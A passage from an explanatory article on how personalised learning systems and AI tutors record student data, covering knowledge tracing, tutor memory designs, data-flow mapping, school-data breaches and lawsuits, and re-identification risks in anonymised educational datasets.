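# Privacy cost in personalised learning: how educational AI systems trade prediction against the exposure of student data

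## What an AI tutor records about a student, and what privacy cost means

Personalised learning systems are programs that adapt teaching to the individual student. Adaptive practice platforms use a student's earlier answers to choose the next exercise. AI tutors, which run on large language models, explain things in conversation and increasingly set exercises too. Both keep records of the student's work to estimate what the student knows. These records are personal data. A company can share them, a thief can copy them, and a model trained on them can sometimes reveal parts of them in its outputs. Schools and developers therefore face a trade-off, because collecting more data about a student may improve prediction and teaching but also exposes more of the student's life. Research on this problem comes from education, machine learning, computer security and data protection law, which do not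 always use the same terms for the same things.

### What one exercise leaves behind

Ana, an invented student, is twelve and doing fractions homework on a tablet. The platform displays 1/3 + 1/4. She sends the tutor a message, then types 7/12, which is right. A fairly ordinary platform could now hold all of the following.

| Kind of record | In Ana's case | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise and skill | 1/3 + 1/4, under "adding fractions with unlike denominators" | The platform's catalogue |
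| Answer | 7/12, correct | Ana types it |
| Attempts and hints | One attempt, no hints opened | The software counts them |
| Timings | Opened at 21:14, answered after 48 seconds | The software's clock |
| Free text | "my mum says make the bottoms the same, is that right? test tomorrow" | Ana types it |
| Device and account | Account number, tablet identifier, internet address | The app or browser sends them |
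| Estimates | 0.775 for mastery of the skill, 0.74 for the chance of a correct answer next time | A model calculates them |

Ana knowingly supplied two of these, the answer and the message. The message also includes details about her mother and her school week that nobody asked for. A designer can decide what a timing field holds, but has much less control over what a child types into a chat box.

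A student's *learner profile* is everything a system stores or infers about them: answers, timings, skill estimates, messages, preferences and background. It includes inferences because people act on them. If an estimate of Ana's skill is wrong, she gets the wrong exercises, and anyone else who sees the estimate gets a false picture of her.

Research datasets usually record much less about each student than a live profile does. *Privacy-Preserving Personalization in Education* (Tertulino and Almeida, 2025) uses public records from ASSISTments, an online tutoring platform, for 2009–2010. Each row contains a student's first attempt at a problem, the skill involved and whether the answer was correct, with identifiers that link rows to a student and put them in order. After filtering, the data cover 1,159 students, 121 skills and 234,294 interactions, or about 200 interactions per student.

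### How answers become a prediction

*Knowledge tracing* uses a student's sequence of answers to estimate how likely the student is to have mastered each skill. The classic method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, goes back to work by Corbett and Anderson in the mid-1990s. It treats each skill as either mastered or not. Mastery can't be observed directly, so the model keeps a probability of it and revises that probability after every answer.

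Four numbers drive the calculation for each skill. Suppose that for fractions they are:

- prior mastery, 0.4: the probability that Ana had the skill before this exercise
- slip, 0.1: the probability of a wrong answer from a student who has the skill
- guess, 0.2: the probability of a right answer from a student who lacks it
- learning rate, 0.1: the probability that a student who lacks the skill picks it up from one practice opportunity

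The update has two steps, which *Deep Knowledge Tracing and Dynamic Student Classification for Knowledge Tracing* (2018) sets out as equations. Step one is Bayes' theorem. Ana could have got 7/12 because she has the skill and did not slip, with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, or because she lacks it and guessed well, with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The new estimate is the share that belongs to mastery:

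0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75

Step two allows for learning during the exercise. There is a 0.25 chance that she lacked the skill, and a tenth of that moves across:

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775

If she had typed 2/7, the common mistake of adding the numerators and denominators separately, step one would have given 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.48), or about 0.08, and the learning step would have raised that to about 0.17.

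The model predicts Ana's next answer by adding the probability that she has mastered the skill and doesn't slip to the probability that she hasn't mastered it but guesses correctly: 0.775 × 0.9 + 0.225 × 0.2 = 0.74. Before the exercise, the same calculation gave 0.48. A second correct answer would raise the estimated probability of mastery to about 0.95, and a platform that moves students on at 0.9 would then stop giving her this kind of fraction problem.

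The calculation used the skill and the fact that the answer was right, but not the time of day, the tablet identifier or the message about her mother. It did not need her earlier answers either, because the 0.4 already summarised them. The system does need past answers from somewhere to set the four numbers. *pyBKT* (2021), a software library for this method, fits the learning, guess and slip rates from historical response logs. The order of answers also matters. With the numbers above, a right answer followed by a wrong one leaves mastery at about 0.37, while a wrong one followed by a right one leaves it at about 0.53, so keeping only totals would lose information that the model can use.

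The standard version simplifies learning by treating skills as independent and mastery as permanent, as *Representation Learning of Auxiliary Concepts for Improved Student Modeling and Exercise Recommendation* (2025) explains. A common extension, which *StanBKT* (2026) includes, adds a fifth number for the probability of forgetting.

### Knowledge-state vectors and student embeddings

Ana's mastery estimate of 0.775 covers only one skill. A *knowledge-state vector* lists a student's mastery scores for every skill, so with the ASSISTments skills it would have 121 entries. A *cognitive diagnosis model* also turns a student's answers into a mastery score for each skill, but typically from one set of answers, such as a test, whereas knowledge tracing follows change over time. A teacher can read such a list, but so can anyone else who obtains it, and a pattern of strengths and gaps across 121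 skills is much more specific to one child than a single mark is.

Neural models are harder to interpret. *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) describes how deep knowledge tracing uses a recurrent network (a neural network that processes a sequence step by step) to represent the student's knowledge as a hidden state. This state is also a list of numbers, but they are not labelled with skills such as "fractions" or "decimals".

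Some models also keep a *student embedding*, a list of learned numbers for each student. In Tertulino and Almeida's recommender, the list has 32 numbers. They start at random values, and training adjusts them until they help predict that student's answers. Tertulino and Almeida compare the list to an individual profile card that can capture, for instance, a tendency to do worse on certain kinds of skill than the student's overall success rate would suggest. The list is not anonymous, even though no single number has a meaning that anyone could look up, because only that student's answers shape it and the model stores it in a row that belongs to that student.

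### What language-model tutors changed

A plain chatbot answers from the current conversation and any documents it retrieves. *Memory-Based vs. Context-Only Conditioning Produces Distinct Behavioral Patterns in Stateful Personalization* (2026) describes a shift towards systems that keep a lasting representation of the user's history and use it in later sessions. General chat services also offer this feature. Dartmouth's guide for its users, *What is Memory and how do I use it?*, describes a service that, once memory is switched on, stores later prompts and can use what it has stored to shape later answers. Users can edit or delete entries, or switch memory off.

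Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DeepTutor* that existing systems at best track coarse lists of skills and miss the reasoning that reveals how a student goes wrong. Their open-source tutor from the University of Hong Kong, also called DeepTutor, therefore saves each complete tutoring interaction as a searchable tree. The top level holds the student's input and a summary, the middle level holds the session plan, and the bottom level holds the detailed steps with their evidence. After every interaction, three software agents search the old trees, compare them with the new one and revise a learner profile. The profile contains a history of topics and performance, an inventory of recurring confusions and wrong-answer patterns, and the tutor's notes on how to teach the student.

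Before each later step, the system retrieves relevant pieces of the old sessions and adds them, with excerpts from the profile, to the language model's prompt. The lesson-planning component receives the history and the confusions, while the component that writes the explanation receives the reflections.

Much of what an AI tutor records about a student is ordinary prose. *DeepTutor memory*, the memory instructions for an earlier release of the HKUDS laboratory's DeepTutor, gave sample entries such as "PhD student in computer science" and "studying for linear algebra exam", and the software loaded the profile into the model's context automatically. In May 2026 a new design replaced the earlier memory files. The *DeepTutor* release page describes three layers: a log of every interaction, which the software only adds to; a set of extracted facts with references back to the log; and a synthesis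 that covers the student's profile, recent activity, scope of knowledge and preferences. The July 2026 *DeepTutor* documentation still describes the three layers and adds that each saved question includes the student's answer, the reference answer and an explanation.

An advantage of this design is that a student can open the files, correct them and trace any claim back to the event behind it, which nobody can do with 32 unlabelled numbers. People also install DeepTutor themselves, so the files are stored wherever they run it. But anyone who sees a sentence about a student can understand it, and each prompt sends some of the profile to the installation's language model, which may belong to an outside company.

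Zhao and colleagues tested DeepTutor on 270 tasks with 90 student profiles. It scored 4.59 out of 5 for personalisation, against 4.24 for a simple tutor on the same underlying model. When they removed its memory, personalisation and the fit of the practice questions fell most. A language model simulated the students, and another did the scoring. People who compared 45 of the sessions broadly agreed with the scoring model's preferences, but the researchers did not measure whether human students learned more. In their paragraph on broader impacts, they warn of invented facts, overconfident explanations and reasoning errors, but do not mention privacy.

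Other tutors infer more than what a student knows. *RegulaTutor* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) interprets a learner's long history in terms of cognition, feelings, motivation and how they manage their own learning. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems with persistent memory, ranks the learner's record as the most sensitive long-term record after the medical chart, and the least governed. This ranking is the survey's judgement rather than a measurement, but the contents of these profiles make it understandable.

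### AUC, the usual measure of prediction

Claims that more data improve prediction usually rest on *AUC* ("area under the curve"), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a model scores five upcoming answers. The three that turn out correct have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the two that turn out wrong have scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Matching each correct answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half.

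AUC can make a tutor's model look better than it is at choosing what a student should practise next. For example, a model might give Ana 0.8 on each of four skills and her classmate Ben 0.3 on the same four. If Ana succeeds on three and Ben on one, the AUC across all eight predictions is 0.75, but the predictions don't show which skill either child should practise next. *Per-student AUC*, which is computed within each student and then averaged, is 0.5 here, no better than chance. In the November 2026 revision of their paper, Tertulino and Almeida report 0.788 overall and 0.736 within students for a neural model trained on pooled records. They treat 0.01 as the smallest difference that matters in practice for recommendations.

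Neither figure measures learning. A model can predict Ana's mistakes very well on a platform that does nothing to correct them.

### Two meanings of "the cost of privacy"

Researchers who protect student data, such as Tertulino and Almeida, often use "the cost of privacy" to mean the accuracy lost through that protection. A parent who hears the phrase is more likely to think of what happens to the child's records. Stronger protection tends to raise the cost in the first sense and lower it in the second.

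From here on, *privacy cost* means the exposure of a student's personal data that a personalised system causes. *Performance loss* means the predictive accuracy or learning benefit that a system loses by protecting student data.

Ana's log shows why it helps to keep them separate. If the platform deletes her tablet identifier and her message after the lesson, privacy cost falls and the mastery estimate stays at 0.775, so there is no performance loss on this measure. If it does not record whether her answers are right, the estimate stays at 0.4 and personalisation stops. Most real choices fall between these two cases. They are harder with a language-model tutor, because the message may well be the data it uses.

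Performance loss is also easier to quantify than privacy cost. It can often be expressed as a single number, such as a 0.01 drop in AUC. Privacy cost has no common unit and depends on what a record contains, who can access it, for how long, and whether they can tell whose it is. Buyers will therefore tend to give performance loss more weight, even when privacy cost matters more.

### Why student data are a special case

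Many of the people in these records are children, who are poorly placed to judge what a profile might reveal later. Data protection law in Brazil and Europe gives them extra protection for that reason. Students also often have to use the platform. An adult can delete a language-learning app, but if Ana's school sets homework on a platform, she can't refuse to use it without missing the homework. Consent from Ana or her parents therefore means little. The platform may also report to her teachers, so an honest question to the tutor can become evidence of weakness.

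The privacy problem gets worse with time. Advertisers' data about adults also go out of date, but a child's record starts earlier and describes someone who is changing faster. Developers intend to keep these records for a long time. Li and colleagues write of "lifelong personalized education", and HKUDS now describes DeepTutor as "Lifelong Personalized Tutoring". A longer history may help a tutor, but the standard tracing model never lowers an estimate just because time has passed, and a prose note that Ana is anxious about tests stays in a log until someone removes it. By the time she is twenty, these records will be of little use for teaching her but will still contain information about her.

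## Trace where the student's profile goes

Ana sees one app, but several organisations may hold parts of her learner profile, each with its own staff, security and deletion practices. A data-flow map lists those copies. A school needs this map before it can judge how much an AI tutor exposes student data, because the vendor's own database holds only one of the copies.

### Drawing the map

Tracing the profile requires a test account for an invented student, an ordinary school tablet and an inspection proxy. The proxy is a program that runs between the tablet and the internet and shows what each app sends.

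1. Open the tutor and touch nothing for a minute. Note every address that receives data and the company that owns it.
2. Answer one exercise, then send the tutor a message with a made-up word in it, such as "quimbleton". The word makes the message easy to find later.
3. Ask the vendor in writing which outside companies its servers send student data to, which fields each one gets and when each one deletes them. The proxy can't answer this if the tutor calls its language model from the vendor's servers and not from the tablet.
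4. Ask the vendor, and whoever runs the school's other systems, for everything they hold on the test student. Search it for the made-up word.
5. Delete the account, wait for as long as the vendor says deletion takes, and ask again. If the word comes back, the deletion failed. If it doesn't, backups and outside copies may still contain it.

For a language-model tutor, the finished map will probably look something like this.

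| Destination | What travels | Who can read it | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rostering and sign-on service | Name, school account, class, teacher; sometimes birth date, home language or disability status | The school, the service and every app the school connects | While the school keeps the connection; each app's copy may outlast it |
| Learning management system | Assignments, marks, submitted work, messages | Teachers, administrators, the company and its support contractors | Possibly years after the course ends |
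| Model provider's interface | The student's message, plus any profile excerpts and old sessions the tutor adds | The provider's systems, and its staff if the terms allow review | Depends on the provider's contract with the vendor |
| Stored memory | Facts, summaries, skill estimates, past conversations | The tutor in every later session, vendor staff, sometimes the student | Until someone deletes it |
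| Analytics and advertising code | Device identifiers, location metadata, pages opened, clicks | The company that supplies the code | Depends on that company's own rules |
| Researchers | Answer logs, sometimes transcripts | The research team, or anyone once the team publishes the data | Nobody can recall a published copy |
| Successor after a sale | Whatever the vendor still holds | The buyer and its staff | Until the buyer deletes it |

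The rostering service is the easiest place to reduce how much student data is shared. A fractions tutor needs a stable account number and a class, but probably not a birth date or a disability code. If the school never sends those fields, nobody has to delete them later.

The student's message may be the smallest part of what the model provider receives. With the excerpts DeepTutor adds to its prompts, a ten-word question from Ana could reach the provider with a paragraph about what confuses her. Removing her name from the prompt helps somewhat, but she may have typed it herself. Noise that a developer adds while training a model doesn't protect this text, because the provider receives it as written.

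A tutor's memory makes student data harder to delete. If the tutor has extracted "anxious about tests" from a conversation, deleting the conversation may leave that fact in place. DeepTutor keeps memory in three layers (log, facts and synthesis), so a deletion has to reach all three.

Companies that hold student data can also be sold. According to the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy's *PowerSchool/Naviance court settlement* (2026), the education software company PowerSchool bought Naviance, a platform that American schools use for college and career planning, in 2021, and the investment firm Bain Capital bought PowerSchool for $5.6 billion in 2024. A school that had picked Naviance for its careers lessons before these sales saw the owner change twice without choosing either buyer. PowerSchool has bought at least 18 education software companies since 2015, according to the Texas Attorney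 General's *Plaintiff’s Original Petition*, filed in the state's lawsuit against it in September 2025. The map should therefore record whether the original limits on data use and retention bind a buyer.

### Why joined profiles expose more than separate ones

Suppose three services hold records from Ana's tablet. The fractions tutor identifies her only by an account number and records that she gets plain calculations right and word problems wrong. A reading app, also without her name, records that she takes twice as long to read a page as most of her class. A school sports app has her full name and her team, which the school prints in its newsletter anyway. Each company's records are fairly harmless on their own.

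All three also hold the tablet's identifier. Anyone who obtains the three sets can use it to match them and find a named twelve-year-old who appears to have a reading difficulty. None of the services recorded that difficulty. The tutor's log alone suggests trouble with maths, and a slow page in the reading app could just mean that the television was on. Ana's name links both logs to her, and together they support a guess that neither supports alone. Even if the guess is wrong, it could harm her if somebody acts on it.

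The joined record is easier to recognise even without the sports app. Say Ana's year group has 600 students, of whom 60 fit the tutor's description and 50 fit the reading app's. If the two descriptions are unrelated, the number who fit both is about

600 × (60/600) × (50/600) = 5

If the profile adds one more detail that a tenth of students share, Ana is probably the only student left. In practice the group shrinks more slowly because traits overlap. Slow readers, for example, also tend to struggle with word problems. But the group still shrinks, and these details may be enough for a classmate or teacher to put a name to the record.

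Identifiers like the one in this example are common. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) lists several on mobile devices, from hardware numbers to the advertising identifier that the operating system assigns. Some are more permanent than others. Third-party code inside an app can access many of these identifiers and does transmit them. Companies also link identifiers across a person's devices, though exactly how is unclear.

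### The case for sharing: the Learning Context proposal

Some researchers make a reasonable argument for letting profiles move more freely between tools. When a student changes tools, the new tutor spends its first sessions collecting information the old one already had. *Learning Context* (Liu, Bradford and colleagues, 30 December 2025), a white paper from Rice University and its partners, proposes a single portable profile to solve this "cold start" problem. The profile would cover the student's knowledge, misconceptions, feelings and motivation, their classmates and teachers, the material, and how all of these change over time.

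In one of the white paper's small experiments, a language model picked three teaching strategies for Maya, an invented calculus student who is anxious about exams. Without her profile, the model consistently picked strategies for teaching the content, such as worked examples. With the profile, it chose "foster growth mindset" in every trial. A profile can therefore change how a tutor chooses to teach, though the experiment couldn't show whether a real student would learn more as a result.

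A second experiment removed one trait at a time from the student's profile and measured how far the model's choices shifted, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1. Removing the student's belief in her own ability shifted them by 0.207, and removing her ability to regulate effort shifted them by 0.080. Removing her favourite hobby, which the researchers had included as a distraction, shifted them by 0.273. Liu and colleagues take this as a reason to filter the profile before it reaches the model, and it is also a good reason not to share the hobby.

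Their last experiment matters more for privacy than they suggest. One model wrote 35 tutoring conversations with simulated students whose traits the researchers had specified, and a second model had to infer those traits from the conversations alone. It identified the student's misconception in 91.4% of cases and the anxiety level in every case, but was right only 68.6% of the time for conscientiousness and 60% for language proficiency. Liu and colleagues conclude that a system should store the traits that take longest to show. But if a transcript alone reveals a student's anxiety, withholding the profile from a company does little for privacy when the company has the transcript. The simulated students were instructed to display their traits, so real children's traits may be harder to infer.

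Under the proposal, a tutoring tool would use the Model Context Protocol to query a server that holds the student's profile. The AI company Anthropic introduced the protocol in 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside data. The tool might request the student's main misconceptions and emotional traits, receive a structured summary instead of the raw records, and send new evidence back after the lesson.

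Liu and colleagues suggest two protections that would change this map. One is distributed storage, which would split the profile across several secure services so that no one could rebuild it from a single breach. The other, which they call "blurring", would give each tool only as much detail as its purpose requires. A program that writes Ana's next exercise might learn that she mishandles unlike denominators, while a school dashboard might get only "fractions: developing".

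Both ideas seem sound, but each gives only partial protection. Splitting the profile across several stores protects against the theft of one store, but much less against the theft of a login that can query all of them, and a useful tutor needs nearly that much access. Removing the student's name from a summary doesn't make it anonymous to the tool that receives it, because the tool can link it to the student whose session it is running.

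The order of work is more questionable. Liu and colleagues recommend first measuring how well a system can guide learning with no privacy restrictions, then adding protections and measuring how much they reduce performance. This would show the performance loss clearly, but the first students would have the fullest profiles and the least protection. The tutor would work from a pruned profile while the complete one stayed in storage for long-term research, so pruning would do little to reduce what a thief could take. However, the plan keeps research analyses in secure environments and releases only vetted aggregates, which is much safer than sending out copies of the logs.

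The proposal does not specify who should own the profile. Before wider use, it requires the tutor to produce a learning gain at least 0.2 standard deviations larger with the profile than without it, and to have no critical privacy violations. This is a sensible test, and until a system passes it, nobody knows how much a portable profile improves learning.

### What school apps send already

Much sharing happens without any such proposal. *Audit finds school-approved apps harvesting student data within seconds* (Bowman, 2026) describes an audit led by the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Australia. The researchers took about 200 Android apps from state education departments' recommendation lists, school resources and the Google Play Store, and monitored what the apps transmitted.

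When opened, 89.3% of the apps sent data to third parties before the user had done anything. Of all the apps, 83.6% sent persistent identifiers, which can be used to track a device across sessions and in other apps, and 67.9% contained trackers such as analytics or advertising tools. Rahat Masood, who led the research, said that the apps needed none of this to run. Tracking a tablet across other apps is hardly necessary for finding out why an app crashes, though a developer may well want analytics for that purpose.

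Only about a quarter of the apps behaved as their privacy policies described, and some that promised "no ads, no tracking" immediately contacted outside analytics services. Apps aimed at children did slightly worse, with 76% having at least one mismatch or distortion in their policies, compared with 67% of general educational apps. Nearly 80% of all the apps also had access keys written into their code, where anyone who takes the app apart can find them.

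The audit measured what data left the device but did not follow it into the recipients' systems. It shows that most of these apps sent out data that could be used to join one child's records across apps, but not how often companies did this. The percentages are also shares of apps, not students, so an app with a million users counts the same as one with fifty.

Masood criticised the people who approve apps for schools for not installing the app and watching its traffic. Many would struggle to find the time. Education Week (2026) reported a Consortium for School Networking survey in which 65% of US school technology leaders named too few staff and no dedicated budget as their main obstacles in cybersecurity. But the first step of the procedure above, opening the app and touching nothing, takes a minute and would have caught most of what the audit found.

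### The Naviance case

In August 2023 a Chicago student, identified in court papers as Q.J., sued over the same kind of tracking code in Naviance. The defendants eventually included PowerSchool, its subsidiary Hobsons, the Chicago Board of Education and Heap, an analytics company.

Q.J. alleged that Naviance contained Heap's session-replay code, which records a visit so that someone can reconstruct it later. According to the complaint, as quoted in *Class Action Accuses PowerSchool of ‘Extreme Invasion’ of Student Privacy*, this code can capture "every click, swipe, tap, pageview and fill". The Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, an advocacy group, lists the data that allegedly went to Google, Microsoft and Heap, including names, ID numbers, demographic information, photographs and survey responses.

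These remain allegations. In August 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the Chicago board and one of the technology companies from the case (Law360, *Q.J. v. PowerSchool Holdings LLC et al*), but that ruling only let the claims continue. In February 2026 the parties asked the court to approve a $17.25 million settlement. It may cover more than 10 million people, according to The Record's *PowerSchool, Chicago Public Schools to settle student data privacy lawsuit*. If all of them claimed, each would get less than $1.75 before legal fees.

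The defendants deny breaking any law, and the settlement does not decide whether they did. Its terms, published on the court-authorised website for *Q.J. v. PowerSchool Holdings LLC, et al*, require PowerSchool to tell students about the analytics and advertising technologies in Naviance, including those from Heap, Google, Microsoft and Gainsight. The dispute was therefore about what this outside code captured and whether students had agreed to it, not really about whether the code was there.

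The settlement's deletion terms show how much work it takes to remove data once it has been shared. Heap would have to delete its main copies within ten days of final judgment and its backups within thirty. PowerSchool would have to instruct Google, Microsoft and the analytics company Hotjar to delete what they hold. For two years, PowerSchool could use third-party code in Naviance only if a new internal committee found the use lawful, though data processors such as cloud hosts would be exempt. These terms depend on final approval, and K-12 Dive gave the hearing date as 19 August 2026. By then some of the data would be five years old, because the settlement covers logins from August 2021 onwards.

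### Three breaches

In the cases so far, a company put the code there on purpose. A breach exposes whatever data a system holds when someone breaks in, and three recent breaches give some idea of the scale.

In December 2024, an attacker used a support contractor's stolen login to get into PowerSchool's student information system, the software that holds a school's official records. PowerSchool has acknowledged that it did not have multi-factor authentication in place, so a password alone was enough. Smalley reports in *Texas sues PowerSchool for breach exposing the data of students and teachers* that the breach affected about 6,500 of the company's 18,000 school and district clients and exposed data on 62.4 million students and 9.5 million teachers. The total isn't settled, as court documents in a class action put it at 50 million students and teachers combined.

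The stolen data included names, addresses, Social Security numbers, grades and medical information. The Record also reports that it included mental health details, disciplinary notes and parents' restraining orders. The Texas Attorney General alleges that the files had 150 fields, that the databases were unencrypted and that PowerSchool kept data it no longer needed. The petition doesn't specify how many years the records covered.

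PowerSchool paid a ransom. According to Texas, the company told schools that the thieves had destroyed the data, relying on a video the thieves had supplied. In May 2025, criminals sent new demands to schools in several US states and in Canada, with samples that matched the stolen files. A Massachusetts college student pleaded guilty to the hack in 2025. Texas sued PowerSchool that September, and K-12 Dive reported in 2026 that a class action against the company was moving forward in federal court.

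In spring 2026, the extortion group ShinyHunters breached Canvas, a learning management system owned by Instructure. LAist reported that, by the group's own count, the breach affected almost 9,000 schools, colleges and education offices. In June, *Canvas breach hit 160 UK unis but caused limited damage* (Scroxton, 2026) gave a fairly reassuring picture for Britain.

A 2026 breach of Canvas exposed more data from the University of Melbourne than was first reported. According to the university's *Canvas LMS cybersecurity incident* (2026), Instructure, which makes Canvas, said on 6 May that the data appeared to include usernames, email addresses and course names. On 12 May it announced an agreement with the attacker, who had returned the data and supplied what Instructure called proof that any copies were gone. In September Instructure provided data confirming that the breach also involved Canvas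 messages from 2019 to May 2026. The university's notice doesn't describe how the attacker got in. By 22 October the university was still analysing the messages and had contacted a small number of students who might be at greater risk of identity theft. It understood that the data had not become public.

Educational Testing Service (ETS) runs California's state tests under contract. *ETS Breach Exposes Millions of California Students' Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) traces the breach to a compromised login. An intruder used the login to copy files from a site for bulk transfers between 22 May and 18 September 2026, and ETS discovered this a week after the copying stopped. *Hackers Steal Personal Data of Millions of California Students in Massive Breach* (Blume, Khouri and Kaleem, 2026) reports that the victims include both current and former students.

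According to Greig's *California warns all public school students of data stolen in contractor breach* (2026), the stolen data included home addresses, birth dates, ethnicity, country of origin, type of disability, test results and whether a student qualified for a programme for homeless children. IntelFusions' *Hackers stole data on millions of California students* (2026) reports that Social Security numbers, passwords and parents' details were not involved, and that the stolen data is of limited use for simple financial fraud but highly personal.

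The records cover everyone enrolled since 2023, as well as students who left a California school as early as 2006 without a confirmed transfer to another. Someone who left at twelve in 2006 is now about 32. As of 20 October 2026, ETS had found no sign that the data were public, and no group had claimed responsibility for the attack. The state was still notifying families and reviewing whether ETS had kept to its contract.

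### What set the size of the loss

None of these breaches involved AI tutoring profiles, as far as the published lists of stolen data show. The Canvas messages come closest, because students wrote them. But tutoring companies store their data in much the same ways, and designers can change the features that made these losses large.

PowerSchool stored its clients' records centrally, and one contractor's login gave access to the records of thousands of them. A tutoring company could instead give each district its own store and credentials, and let support staff open only one store at a time, for a limited period. A stolen login would then expose one district's records. But support would be slower, and it would be harder to train one model on all students' answers.

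The longer a company keeps student profiles, the more of them a thief can steal. An AI tutor might have 60,000 students who each use it for six years, with 10,000 joining and 10,000 leaving every year. If the company deletes profiles when students leave, a thief would find 60,000. If it keeps them for another ten years, the thief would find 160,000, most of them belonging to people who no longer benefit from the service.

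Free text adds to the data the company stores. Suppose each student sends 20 messages a week for 40 weeks, or 800 a year. Current students have been there for three years on average, so their stored messages total 144 million. Students who left in the past ten years add another 480 million. If the company deleted each message after four weeks, it could serve the same students with the same tutor and never hold more than about 4.8 million messages, 130 times fewer.

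Messages are also the part of a profile whose contents nobody can list in advance. Instructure could name the account fields within days, but Melbourne was still working through its messages more than five months after the first warning. The university now tells students not to send confidential personal or health information through Canvas. That advice is sensible for a messaging system, but an AI tutor can't rely on it when it asks a twelve-year-old to explain what worries her about fractions.

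The system has to delete students' text by a set deadline, before a breach can expose it, because the PowerSchool case shows that a thief's promise to delete stolen data can't be relied on. Deleting all of Ana's messages would not change her mastery estimate, but a tutor like DeepTutor would lose some personalisation. Its designer could keep a short note, such as "adds denominators when tired", with an expiry date, and delete the conversation it came from.

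## Test what an outsider can learn from released data and models

A vendor that deletes Ana's messages on time may still pass her answer log to researchers, or sell other schools a model trained on her answers. It will normally remove her name first. To find out how well that protects her, someone has to try to identify her anyway, with the knowledge and tools a real outsider would have.

### Describe the outsider

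A threat model describes who the outsider is, what they already know and what they can see or query. A release can protect Ana from one outsider and expose her to another, so a test result means little without a threat model. A classmate knows her age and remembers which evenings they did homework together, but will probably never see the vendor's database. A thief with a stolen school register can compare its names and birth dates with anything the vendor publishes later.

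*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) separates attacks by what the attacker is trying to do: find out whether a person's record was in a dataset, infer one sensitive fact about the person, or reconstruct whole records.

What an outsider can learn from a trained model also depends on their access to it. Someone with black-box access can query the model and read its predictions. Someone with grey-box access can also see some of the model's internal values, such as a knowledge-state vector that the platform displays as a chart.

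### Look for students in a table without names

Suppose Ana's school gives researchers this table for a group of ten.

| Row | Age | Gender | Home language | Word-problem mastery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Girl | English | 0.91 |
| 2 | 12 | Girl | English | 0.64 |
| 3 | 12 | Girl | Portuguese | 0.31 |
| 4 | 11 | Girl | English | 0.35 |
| 5 | 11 | Girl | English | 0.38 |
| 6 | 12 | Boy | English | 0.83 |
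| 7 | 12 | Boy | English | 0.47 |
| 8 | 11 | Boy | English | 0.69 |
| 9 | 11 | Boy | English | 0.88 |
| 10 | 11 | Boy | Urdu | 0.52 |

Age, gender and home language form a *quasi-identifier*, a set of details that an outsider may already know and can use to narrow down the rows. Only rows 3 and 10 have a combination that no other row shares, so the table's uniqueness is 2 out of 10, or 20%. Row 3 is Ana's, and a classmate who knows that she speaks Portuguese at home can find it and read the 0.31.

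A table is *k-anonymous* if every row shares its quasi-identifier with at least k − 1 other rows. This one is 1-anonymous, which gives no protection. Removing the language column makes it 2-anonymous, because the smallest groups then have two members. Removing the ages as well leaves a group of five girls and a group of five boys, so the table is 5-anonymous. But without the language column, researchers can't study how home language affects students' performance on word problems, which may be why they wanted the data.

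Even a correctly k-anonymous table can reveal private information about students. In the 2-anonymous version, both 11-year-old girls score below 0.4, so anyone who knows one of them learns that she struggles with word problems without working out which row is hers.

Harvard and MIT published records of 476,532 students from edX, their online course platform, after privacy experts had prepared the data to be 5-anonymous. Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, found that 7.1% of the students were unique when an outsider combined all the details that the publishers considered potentially public. The publishers had checked several sets of these details separately, but never all of them together. Many students had left their gender, birth year or education blank, which would make an outsider less sure of a match, but 1.9% of the students, more than 9,000 people, would be unique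 whatever the missing values were.

Cohen also worked out how many students particular outsiders could single out. An employer with a job applicant's CV would know the applicant's course certificates and basic background. Among the 16,224 students who had earned a certificate, 34.2% were unique on those details, or 4.5% after allowing for blanks. Classmates could count one another's forum posts, and those counts alone would let at least 23 classmates single out each of 120 students.

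To try the employer's attack, Cohen paid $119.95 for a month's subscription to LinkedIn's recruitment service and searched for 135 of the students. Cohen re-identified three, with an estimated confidence of 90–95%. All three had failed to complete a course, and anyone who made the match could see this in the edX data. Three is a small number, but a cheap account can see only some of LinkedIn's profiles, and a recruiter would have better access. After Cohen reported the problem, Harvard and MIT replaced the dataset with a heavily redacted one.

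### Why long activity logs are harder to protect

A row in the class table has three details that an outsider might know, but a term of activity on a learning platform has thousands, because every click has a time. Suppose a school has 752 students and, in any given minute when Ana is working, a tenth of the other 751 are working too. Someone who knows one such minute still has about 75 other candidates. The expected number falls to 7.5 with two minutes, 0.75 with three and 0.075 with four, at which point Ana is very probably the only match. As with joined profiles, overlap makes the number fall more slowly, because students in the same lesson are active together.

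Removing names and background details does little to prevent re-identification. *Quantifying the Re-identification Risk of Event Logs for Process Mining* (2020) examined 12 published logs of people and cases moving through organisations' procedures. In one log, background attributes made only 1.1% of cases unique, while the trace of activities made 84.4% unique. In 11 of the 12 logs, more than 62% of cases were unique even when the outsider knew only a random selection of points from the trace.

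### The Kyoto study of learning logs

The most direct evidence from education comes from *The Third-Party Access Effect* (Ito, Hsu and Ogata, 2026), a Kyoto University study that tested four sets of logs without names. Two came from BookRoll, an e-book reader for course materials, and each covered four months. One included 51 students on a university course and the other 752 secondary school students. The remaining two were public datasets. One contained two weeks of vocabulary lessons from 115,222 Duolingo users, and the other, EdNet, contained 15 months of English exercises from 297,915 users of a test-preparation app.

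The researchers rounded every timestamp to the minute. They then picked a student, took a few random minutes from that student's log and counted how many students in the dataset had been active in all of them. If there was only one, the student could be singled out from those minutes. They repeated this across students and random draws to calculate the share of students singled out, which they call *unicity*.

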